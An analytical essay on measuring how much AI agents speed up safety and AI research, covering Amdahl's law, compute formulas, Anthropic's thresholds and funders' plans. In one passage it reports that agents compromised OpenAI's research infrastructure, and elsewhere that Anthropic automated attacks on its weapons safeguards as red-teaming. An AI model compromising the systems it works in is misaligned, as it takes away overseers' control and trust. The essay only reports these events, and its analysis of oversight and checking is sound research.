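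As with Goodfire's parallel agents, copies of one model may make the same mistake. Suppose agents write ten papers and conclude in each that a new model is safe. If all ten papers rely on one mistaken assumption, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, and someone who counts them as independent will be far too confident that the model is safe.

Other sciences have tolerated flawed judgement because later experiments exposed the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, since a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their argument is about the final decision that a very capable system is safe, and it applies less to an ordinary experiment on a current model, where a wrong result usually wastes some weeks of a team's time.

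The evidence up to autumn 2026 favours a lag, because the newest models in these tests did much better on scored work than on judgement. It doesn't show how long the lag will last, and models can improve at both without the gap closing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the models' training data ends, then comparing how well agents and people continue the work. Anthropic could also use data it already has, by publishing each new model's results on the 127 well-chosen moments. If the 20% rises towards 50% with the same judge, judgement is catching up.

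## Converting faster researchers into faster research

If agents improve faster at coding than at judgement, judgement will fill more of a researcher's week and limit how fast her research can go. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the parts of a job that haven't become faster cap the speed of the whole.

Take a researcher who codes for four hours a day and spends the other four reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes her coding four times as fast and changes nothing else, she can finish her old day's work in five hours, a speedup of 1.6x. The general calculation is:

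speedup on old tasks = 1 ÷ (share of time not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speedup)

Here that is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6. Even instant coding would get her only to 2x.

In practice she will probably keep working eight hours. If she still codes for four of them, she produces code that would have taken 16 hours by hand, plus four hours of other work. She therefore does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a 2.5x speedup on new tasks. This exceeds the 2x ceiling from Amdahl's law, but that ceiling applies to a fixed set of tasks. By the square-root formula that METR used for its engineer, her value gain is 2x.

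### The code-review backlog

The calculation assumes that writing more code doesn't create more of the other work. But at Anthropic, merging more code created more work for human reviewers, and review became a bottleneck. Anthropic describes this as its own encounter with Amdahl's law.

Suppose each engineer on a team codes for five hours a day, reviews colleagues' code for one and does other work for two. Now suppose AI makes coding four times as fast but doesn't speed up review. If everyone kept coding for five hours, there would be four times as much code to review, and the working day would last 11 hours. To fit everything into eight, each engineer has to cut coding to about 3.3 hours and spend 2.7 on review. The team then produces 2.7 times as much code rather than four, and review grows from an eighth of the day to a third.

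Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it merges. In the company's test on past changes, Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Its review is useful, since people had missed all of those bugs, but it isn't good enough to replace human review. If Claude's review halved the time people need to review each change, the team in the example would produce 3.4 times as much code as it used to.

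Along with a backlog of code, Anthropic now has far more ideas, tools and simulations from its staff than it can pursue, so somebody has to choose between them. Anthropic expects that organisations may get better at finding and fixing such bottlenecks, which would raise the ceiling over time.

### Adding compute

Experiments also need chips, and a faster researcher doesn't get more of them. In the Redwood Research post on the 4x survey figure, Greenblatt proposes a formula for algorithmic research, the work of getting better models from the same amount of computing power:

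pace of algorithmic research = (serial speedup)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because a company whose staff worked twice as fast, with twice the compute for experiments, should do research twice as fast. If compute stays fixed, the gain is smaller. A serial speedup of 1.6x then makes research 1.6^0.55, or about 1.3, times as fast, and a speedup of 4x makes it about 2.1 times as fast.

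The result depends on which speedup goes into the formula. For the researcher who codes half the day, her value gain of 2x is the closest match to a serial speedup, and it gives a result of about 1.5x. Using her 1.6x speedup on old tasks would make the result slightly too low, and using her 2.5x on new tasks would make it too high.

AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to larger runs. If a 4x serial speedup makes algorithmic progress 2.15 times as fast, overall progress speeds up by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75x.

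All these constants are guesses. Greenblatt also finds exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 on the speedup somewhat plausible, and trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30x.

| Exponent on the serial speedup | Research pace at 1.6x | Research pace at 4x | AI progress overall at 4x | Serial speedup needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15x | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.3x | 2.1x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
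| 0.7 | 1.4x | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The choice of exponent hardly matters for a 1.6x speedup, but to double the pace of AI progress, researchers would have to work about four times as fast under one exponent and 21 times as fast under another.

Kwa, who inferred a researcher speedup of about 2.5x from Anthropic's code output, estimates that compute is also growing about threefold a year. Under Greenblatt's formula, that growth alone multiplies the pace of research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If compute grew eightfold and researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a factor of two.

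### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

That factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

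In April 2026, the system card for Mythos Preview reported that the 4x productivity gain from the staff survey translated into less than a doubling of research speed. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40x. Greenblatt's formula gives a required gain of 5.3x, and Greenblatt's reading of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives around 8x.

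Anthropic didn't publish the calculation behind its estimate, but if two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, a 40x speedup doubles overall progress only when the exponent on the speedup is about 0.25. That is a little below the lowest value Greenblatt finds plausible. With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, a 40x speedup would make AI progress more than five times as fast, though 40x is outside the range where Greenblatt trusts the formula.

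The two sides may also mean different things by a gain. Anthropic stresses that speeding up individual tasks doesn't speed up research to the same degree. If its 4x is a survey impression that corresponds to a much smaller serial speedup, a survey answer of 40x might correspond to a serial speedup much nearer to 5x. Greenblatt would accept that reading but wants Anthropic to state it explicitly. Anthropic should do so, because on a literal reading it could see a 10x serial speedup and still think it was well short of the threshold.

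METR raised a related problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6. The report relied mainly on evidence that the model couldn't replace entry-level researchers. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it based that view largely on evidence from outside the report and found the report's own case inadequate. It argued that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress might still speed up massively if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction.

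By Amdahl's law, if setting the direction used to take a tenth of researchers' time and everything else now took no time, they would do their old work ten times as fast. Greenblatt's formula converts that 10x into 3.5x for algorithmic research and 2.7x for AI progress overall, so the pace of progress would more than double with people still in charge of every project.

Anthropic also tracks outcomes directly, by combining many benchmarks into one capability score and measuring how fast it rises. In April the score was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not contributed significantly to those gains, but it withheld the details as sensitive.

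In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had sped up its research significantly, but had not yet doubled its speed. By September, newer models were again improving at roughly the old rate, but from a higher starting point. Anthropic interpreted this as a one-time jump, but warned that its indicators lag and could miss a very recent acceleration.

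METR's October assessment has the most recent estimate of the pace, with a central figure of 2x and a range of 1.3x to 3x. If AI caused 60% of the increase, Greenblatt's formula implies a serial speedup of about 3.2x at the central figure and 1.5x to 6.5x across the range. So even a careful estimate of the pace leaves wide uncertainty about how much faster the researchers are.

### What changes for safety research

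Greenblatt guessed these exponents for AI development in general. Nobody has estimated them for safety research, so applying the formula there gives an inference rather than a measurement.

The exponents probably differ a lot between projects. Someone studying GPT-2 on a single machine rarely waits for chips, so the exponent on her speedup might be 0.9, and a 1.6x speedup in her work would speed up the research by 1.5x. A team that tests a training method on production models depends much more on compute. With an exponent of 0.3, the same 1.6x speedup would speed up the team's research by only 1.15x.

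The last step of Greenblatt's calculation doesn't carry over to safety research at all. A larger training run makes a model more capable without anyone having a new idea, but nobody learns from it whether the model is honest. For safety, it makes more sense to use the figure for the pace of research than the one for overall AI progress.

Outside groups also pay for agents from the same budget as their experiments. If agents make a team's researchers 1.6x faster but the team cuts its experiment compute by a fifth to pay for them, the standard exponents imply that its research speeds up by 1.17x, compared with 1.3x if compute had stayed the same. And if a company's compute for capabilities research triples each year while its safety team's stays flat, safety research falls behind capabilities research even if AI helps both groups equally.

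The formula leaves out checking. Suppose four members of a five-person team each finish one study a month, and the fifth can check five studies a month. If agents make the first four 2.5 times as fast, they finish ten studies a month, but the fifth can still check only five. The team then produces five checked studies a month instead of four, a gain of 1.25x, and another five go unchecked each month.

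The team can do better by moving people to checking. With a third of its time on checking, it would finish and check about 8.3 studies a month, a 2.1x gain. But if studies done by agents take twice as long to check, half the team's time has to go to checking and the gain drops to 1.6x. Both estimates assume that everyone can check as well as the original checker, which is doubtful for work like interpreting an honesty test.

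Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research less than capabilities research. They suggest starting with staff surveys and evaluations of how well AI does each kind of work, since trials take much more effort. A company could also count how many finished safety studies are waiting for someone to check them.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI has made research much faster, discoveries should be arriving more often. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change around January 2026 in public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

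| Public record | Earlier rate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers on arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess engine Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No sign of acceleration |

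The clearest rise is in disclosed security flaws, but it doesn't show that each security researcher works several times as fast. People may have just spent far more money on searching. The more severe categories also grew less. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit rose 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number disclosed rose 45%.

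METR found that AI has probably sped up mathematics, but that the speedup is hard to measure. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration.

Algorithms are closest to what Greenblatt's formula describes, and here METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records. This surprised METR, because researchers had reported that AI could improve algorithms cheaply. One possible explanation is that companies keep cheaper ways to train models secret. The public record may therefore be least informative about the research that the laboratories say is speeding up.

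Modest gains would also be hard to detect. Mathematicians solved 13 of the problems on Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Working 1.3 times as fast would add about one solution every two years, which nobody could distinguish from luck. The flat records are evidence against a fourfold acceleration of public work on algorithms, but they are compatible with most of the middle column of a table like Greenblatt's, where researchers are up to 4x faster and research speeds up much less.

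AI progress can also speed up because of a new training method, without any researcher working faster. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, and it attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that comes close to real AI research. People compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight chips. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

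The 31x speedup applies to the training code, not to the people who wrote it. Only four of the records are credited to an AI agent, each with a human partner. None of the four came from the deeper ideas, although one agent noticed that the code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. By August there were five such records, which together accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

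METR cautions against concluding that agents have only shallow ideas, because recent human records look similar. Shallow and moderate ideas also produced most of the improvement, about 21x of the 31x. The contest doesn't record failed attempts, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them, so nobody can calculate a speedup from it. Records started falling more regularly from September 2025, and some contributors may have used AI without saying so. But if agents were making this kind of research several times as fast, the effect should have appeared first in a contest with a clear score and quick feedback, and it hadn't clearly appeared there by August.

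### Counting safety results

Nobody appears to have published a comparable series for safety research by early December 2026. The field has no agreed list of open problems like Green's and no single score like a training time. METR notes that such numbers usually exist only where results are easy to check, so the parts of safety research that are easiest to measure are also those that agents speed up most.

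Paper counts are a poor measure of research progress, as Brand (2026) shows in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, an analysis of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work before formal publication. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI, but papers didn't seem to contain more results, as measured by figures, tables and theorems. Errors in mathematical theorems hadn't become less common since 2022. Output per author had risen, mostly because papers had more coauthors. If four people who used to write one paper each now sign all four, each person's output quadruples even though the total number of papers stays the same.

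Counting safety papers would also leave out the work that companies keep private, and it would give a paper that wrongly reassures readers about a model the same weight as one that reports a real fault.

In the security data, the count of flaws that attackers exploit is smaller than the count of reported flaws, but more informative. A safety team could similarly get a better measure by counting the findings that another team has reproduced, or that changed how a company trained or released a model. These counts would be small and would often arrive a year or more after the work. They would also depend on whether companies act on their safety teams' findings, so a low count might mean that the research was slow or that nobody acted on it.

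## Checking a plan against the measured speedup

Funders and research leaders have to commit money and staff long before anyone can count checked safety results. In 2026 several said they expected AI to automate research, or to transform the world soon, and that they had changed what they fund, hire for or study. Hardly any said how large a speedup they were counting on.

### OpenAI's dates

In July 2023, when most programmers used AI only to complete lines or answer questions, OpenAI announced a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems. Nobody had yet measured how much AI sped up research, so the goal was a forecast. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Chen and colleagues still cite the announcement for the idea that laboratories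 may eventually let agents automate alignment research.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set new target dates in October 2025. He thought it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). These targets are for AI research in general, but OpenAI expects the same system to be able to work on alignment.

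In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first target by its own measurements. It published figures on agent use, experiments and success rates, but did not give a speedup or a pass mark for the intern. Its definition of the intern covers well-defined tasks "under human direction", which fits the finding that people stepped in on over half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. A safety team can reasonably plan on agents that need this much steering. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't match its figures, and that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

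The March 2028 target is still a forecast, and safety problems could delay it. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It restricted its strongest class of models on August 7, and the computing allocated to that class in the training work it analysed fell by another 59% in the following week. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Anyone whose plan needs the 2028 system on time is assuming that a slowdown won't happen or won't affect the date.

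### What funders changed

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from about September 2026, says that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The head of its AI safety grantmaking now expected it sooner than before because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience with the tools. None of this is an estimate of how much faster grantees work with AI.

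Coefficient Giving's expectation of powerful AI has so far led it to pay for more people. It encourages grantees to ask for more money for both computing and salaries. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. If it expected agents to replace researchers soon, it might fund less human work.

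*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post from Coefficient Giving, says the funder closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding founders and helping them start new organisations. The post cites shorter timelines and mentions that many employees of AI companies expect full automation of AI research and development within a year or two. That is a forecast from people whose employers hope to achieve it. The main problem the post describes is a shortage of people who can judge grants, which faster coding does not fix.

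There is no basis for citing the UK AI Security Institute's change of plans for its Alignment Project as a bet on automation, because the institute gave no reason for it. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants to 60 projects and plans for a second round. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still listed summer as the expected time for applications to reopen. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. Several researchers from the team that ran the fund had left to start a new organisation, which may explain the change.

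OpenAI gave the same fund $7.5 million. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it concentrates on scalable methods and wants outside groups to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. It bases this division on who has access to frontier models and computing, and on the value of approaches that don't all fail together, without assuming any particular speedup.

### Resolution's bet

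The UK researchers helped to found Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to invest heavily in automating alignment theory and experiments. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentorship, and admits that this could reduce their opportunities.

Resolution cites two pieces of evidence that automated alignment research may now be possible. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, so they can run experiments, and frontier models have begun to produce new mathematics, including a result that settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős. This evidence shows what AI can do, but not how much sooner a team of alignment theorists will finish its work, and Resolution says it isn't confident automation will work in time. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces a group that studies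 the theory of rational agents. The group joined partly to speed up its work with AI, but a researcher says in the announcement that it is "not clear" how much this will help.

In July, Coefficient Giving gave Resolution its largest AI safety grant so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. Splitting a grant like this is sensible when its central assumption is uncertain. But both published conditions concern what goes into the research, so Resolution could meet them even if automation sped nothing up. A measured speedup would also be a poor condition, because Resolution would then have a reason to report a large one. Coefficient Giving could instead ask an outside reviewer whether semi-automated projects had produced results that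 held up.

### Almost nobody gives a number

Some individual researchers have also changed their plans. In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt also describes building a system of agents to automate small safety projects. On fairly straightforward projects, it completed pieces of work that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. David Africa, an alignment researcher, argued in March that funders should stop paying for people to implement other people's ideas.

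| Plan or statement | Speedup given | Present or forecast | Newest evidence by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alignment team, July 2023 | None | Forecast for 2027 | No measured speedup in research |
| Africa, March 2026 | About 2x, for one kind of work | Forecast for the next 18 months | Late-2025 developer trial: 1.04x to 1.22x |
| Redwood Research, spring 2026 | None for safety projects | Present experiments and a forecast | The same trial, and transcripts from seven METR staff |
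| Coefficient Giving, May to September 2026 | None | Forecast | Anthropic's survey answer of about 4x |
| Resolution, June and July 2026 | None | Mostly forecast | Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | None | Present intern, forecast researcher | Its own 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |

Only Africa gives a speedup, and only for one kind of work. The funders and research leaders mostly cite what AI systems can do, how much people use them, or how soon they expect far stronger ones. Those may be good reasons to act, but an outsider can't compare them with the results of a trial or a survey.

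Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities in 2026, but Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of current safety work, so it doesn't belong in such a list.

### Africa's case for funding judgement

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four kinds of task:

- **Specified execution**, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model. Africa expected near-full automation of most such alignment tasks within 6 to 12 months, so by March 2027 at the latest.
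- **Open-ended technical work**, such as designing a new test for sycophancy. Africa expected progress here to be slower and to depend on the field.
- **Formalisation**, which turns a vague worry into a precise question. An example is defining "deceptive alignment", where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, well enough to write a test for it. Africa expected AI to help by "something like 2x", with no sudden jump within 18 months.
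- **Strategic judgement**, such as deciding what the field should work on. Africa suspected that this would be the last to go.

Africa argues that as execution takes less effort, people who can choose good questions become more valuable. Africa therefore recommends that grants go to open-ended technical work and formalisation, and that research teams build tools that hand execution to agents.

Africa doesn't state an overall speedup, but the forecast implies one. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time on execution, a quarter on formalisation and a quarter on strategy. If execution takes no time, formalisation goes twice as fast and strategy doesn't change, her old work takes 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375 of the time, a speedup of 2.7x. If she also needs a tenth of her old week to check the agents' work, the speedup falls to 2.1x, so even a bold forecast of automated execution implies about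 a doubling.

The forecast for execution relies partly on METR's time horizon, which Africa put at about 14.5 hours. Africa expected it to double every 129 days and reach four to five days by April 2027. At that rate, it would grow to about 103 hours in a year, which is four to five days only if each day is 24 hours. METR counts hours of human work, so the correct figure is nearly 13 working days, and the forecast is less cautious than it looks.

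The claim about formalisation has much less evidence behind it. Africa reports that three of five research agendas said they hadn't found the right precise questions, and calls the quantitative evidence "Thin!".

Some evidence suggests that judgement is less scarce than Africa thinks. Agents in Chen and colleagues' August experiment did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. Greenblatt argues that much current progress in AI comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a lot. Both points apply best where a quick test can separate good ideas from bad ones. On Greenblatt's own small safety projects, the biggest remaining obstacle was that agents made poor choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. Greenblatt often made up for this by having them do the project far more thoroughly, which uses more computing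 and produces a lot of low-value work.

A harder problem for Africa is how researchers acquire judgement. Resolution says that long experience and intensive mentorship are how people currently learn which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Many junior researchers get that experience by carrying out other people's ideas. If funders stop paying them to do so, the field will have fewer people with good judgement in a few years. Africa could reply that powerful AI may arrive before then, but the advice would then depend on a forecast about timelines as well as one about automation.

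Checking also requires some of the skills that Africa would stop funding. Someone has to notice that a perfect score came from a bug, and people who have never built such an experiment may not know where to look. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated alignment research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, which would make this skill more valuable.

Africa's advice is therefore good for a job that only involves writing code to a specification, but it is a poor reason to stop funding junior researchers, who can learn to check agents' work while they learn to choose what to work on.

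### Two opposite mistakes

A planner who budgets for a forecast 3x speedup while the actual speedup is still 1.5x will run out of money halfway through. The median respondent in METR's survey reported a 3x speedup, but that figure applies to the tasks people chose with AI available. Respondents' median value gains were between 1.4x and 2x. A team leader who treats the 3x as the gain on a fixed project makes the same mistake as the planner, but with a current figure instead of a forecast.

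The opposite mistake is to plan as if AI still slowed people down. A project that takes 24 months without AI would take 28.6 months at METR's early 2025 figure of 0.84x, but 16 months at a 1.5x speedup. A funder with 144 months of salary to spend who planned around 0.84x would approve five such projects instead of nine.

The tools have changed too much for that. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later wrote that he had never felt so far behind. Wiblin credits the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which made it quicker to delegate many well-specified tasks than to do them. Stories like this are weak evidence of how large a speedup is, since the developers in METR's earlier trial also believed AI had sped them up when it hadn't. But METR's later trial pointed towards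 a speedup and probably understated it, and the work records from 2026 all moved in the same direction.

Wiblin also warns against the opposite mistake. By METR's rule of thumb, an agent always completes about a third of the tasks at its time horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. A plan that gives an agent tasks at its time horizon should therefore include human time for the ones it fails.

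### When a plan may run ahead of measurement

A planner who waits for a trial will always act on evidence about old tools. METR's first trial measured work done mostly in February and March 2025, and experienced users had changed their minds about agents by the end of that year. Some preparation also can't be hurried. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. Resolution adds that independent groups may need strong security before AI companies will let them use unreleased models.

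We can roughly estimate whether preparing for better agents is worthwhile. Suppose a researcher spends three months now building scoring systems and tidying the team's records, so that the team can use much better agents in month 12 instead of month 18. At today's 1.5x speedup, the researcher would otherwise have done 4.5 months' worth of unassisted work in that time. If the better agents bring a 3x speedup, each person works at 3x instead of 1.5x for six months, a gain of nine months' worth of unassisted work. For a researcher working alone, the preparation is worthwhile if the chance of a 3x speedup is above one half. A team of five would gain 45 months, so the chance only needs to be above one in ten.

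That argument supports preparing for automation, but not cutting what a team would need if automation came late. Scoring systems and clear records are also useful at a 1.5x speedup, but a team that lets its experienced engineers go can't quickly get them back.

Anthropic committed to a plan early and still included a way to test it. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It expected to use "significant automation", had moderate confidence of success and set a deadline of January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran from April to September, and completed the goal on October 6. Anthropic judged its own success, and the result doesn't measure how much faster its staff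 work. But it chose the comparison before it knew the result, and none of the plans in the table above includes a comparison as clear.

### Start now or wait a year

Sometimes a planner can put off a project until the tools improve. Suppose a project needs 24 months of one unassisted researcher's time, and the speedup is 1.5x now and 3x from month 12. A researcher who starts now does 18 months of that work in the first year. The remaining six take two months at 3x, so she finishes in month 14 after 14 months of labour. If she waits until month 12, the whole project takes eight months of labour at 3x and she finishes in month 20.

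Waiting saves six months of labour and delays the result by six months. She can benefit from waiting only if she has other useful work to do during the first year, and whether she does benefit depends on what kind of work it is.

Suppose first that AI speeds up her other work just as much. Both schedules then produce the same total by month 20, but waiting delays the project. If she starts now, she has six months left for other work at 3x, worth 18 unassisted months. If she waits, she spends the first 12 months on other work at 1.5x, which is also worth 18.

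Now suppose her other work is choosing research questions with colleagues, which AI doesn't speed up in either year. By month 20, she will have had 12 months for that work if she waits to start the project, but only six if she starts it now. She gains by first doing the work AI won't help with and leaving the coding until agents are better at it, provided nobody needs the project's result sooner.

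The gain shrinks quickly if the forecast is wrong. METR's respondents expected their value gain to rise by a quarter in a year, which would raise a 1.5x gain to about 1.9x.

| Speedup after a year | Start now: finish | Wait: finish | Labour if she waits | Labour saved | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Month 14 | Month 20 | 8 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.9x | Month 15.2 | Month 24.8 | 12.8 months | 2.4 months | 9.6 months |
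| 1.5x (no rise) | Month 16 | Month 28 | 16 months | None | 12 months |

If the speedup doesn't rise, waiting delays the project by a full year and saves no labour. The example also assumes that AI speeds up all 24 months of work. If six of those months are spent waiting for training runs or outside review, stronger agents won't shorten them, and the project should start earlier.

A planner can often avoid the choice by splitting the project. The researcher could settle on the research question and run a small pilot now, then leave the large, repetitive experiments for later. She would learn early if the idea was bad, and the pilot would show how much agents help with this kind of work.

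### Reviewing a plan

A reviewer needs the plan, the dates of its evidence and an hour or two with whoever wrote it.

1. **Find the speedup.** If the plan doesn't state one, divide the time the work would take without AI by the staff time in the budget. A budget of ten researcher-months for 24 months' work implies 2.4x.
2. **Date it.** Write down whether the team has this speedup today or expects it later, and in which month the plan first relies on it.
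3. **Split the work.** List separately the tasks with an automatic score, the tasks that need judgement, the checking, and the time spent waiting for computing or other people. Apply the speedup only where there is evidence for it.
4. **Compare it with the nearest measurement.** For a project with fixed aims, that means a speedup on old tasks, from similar work with similar tools. Where only surveys or transcripts exist, treat their figures as likely to be too high.
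5. **Run the plan again at a lower speedup.** Use 1.2x as well as the author's figure. If the team would make the same choices at both, the argument about the number can stop there.
6. **Mark what can't be undone.** Closing a training programme or losing experienced staff needs much stronger evidence than buying more agent time for a quarter.
7. **Set a date and a test.** Agree now on what the team should have finished by then, who outside the project will check it, and what happens if it falls short.

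The team should also agree on what would make it change the plan before that date.

| Observation | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| A trial with safety researchers and current agents finds less than the assumed speedup | Extend the budget or cut the number of projects |
| The team finishes more studies, but unchecked ones pile up | Move money from agents to people who can check |
| Checked results rise well above the previous year's with the same staff and computing | Raise the assumed speedup for that kind of work |
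| Agents complete multi-day tasks without people stepping in, and the results hold up | Hand over larger pieces and reconsider posts that only implement |
| New tools can test whether a formal definition captures the original worry | Revisit Africa's 2x for formalisation, since Africa expects such tools to speed this work up more than anything else would |
| A company restricts its strongest model, or prices rise | Recalculate with the model the team can actually use |
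| A forecast date passes without the promised system | Keep paying for the human work that the system was meant to replace |
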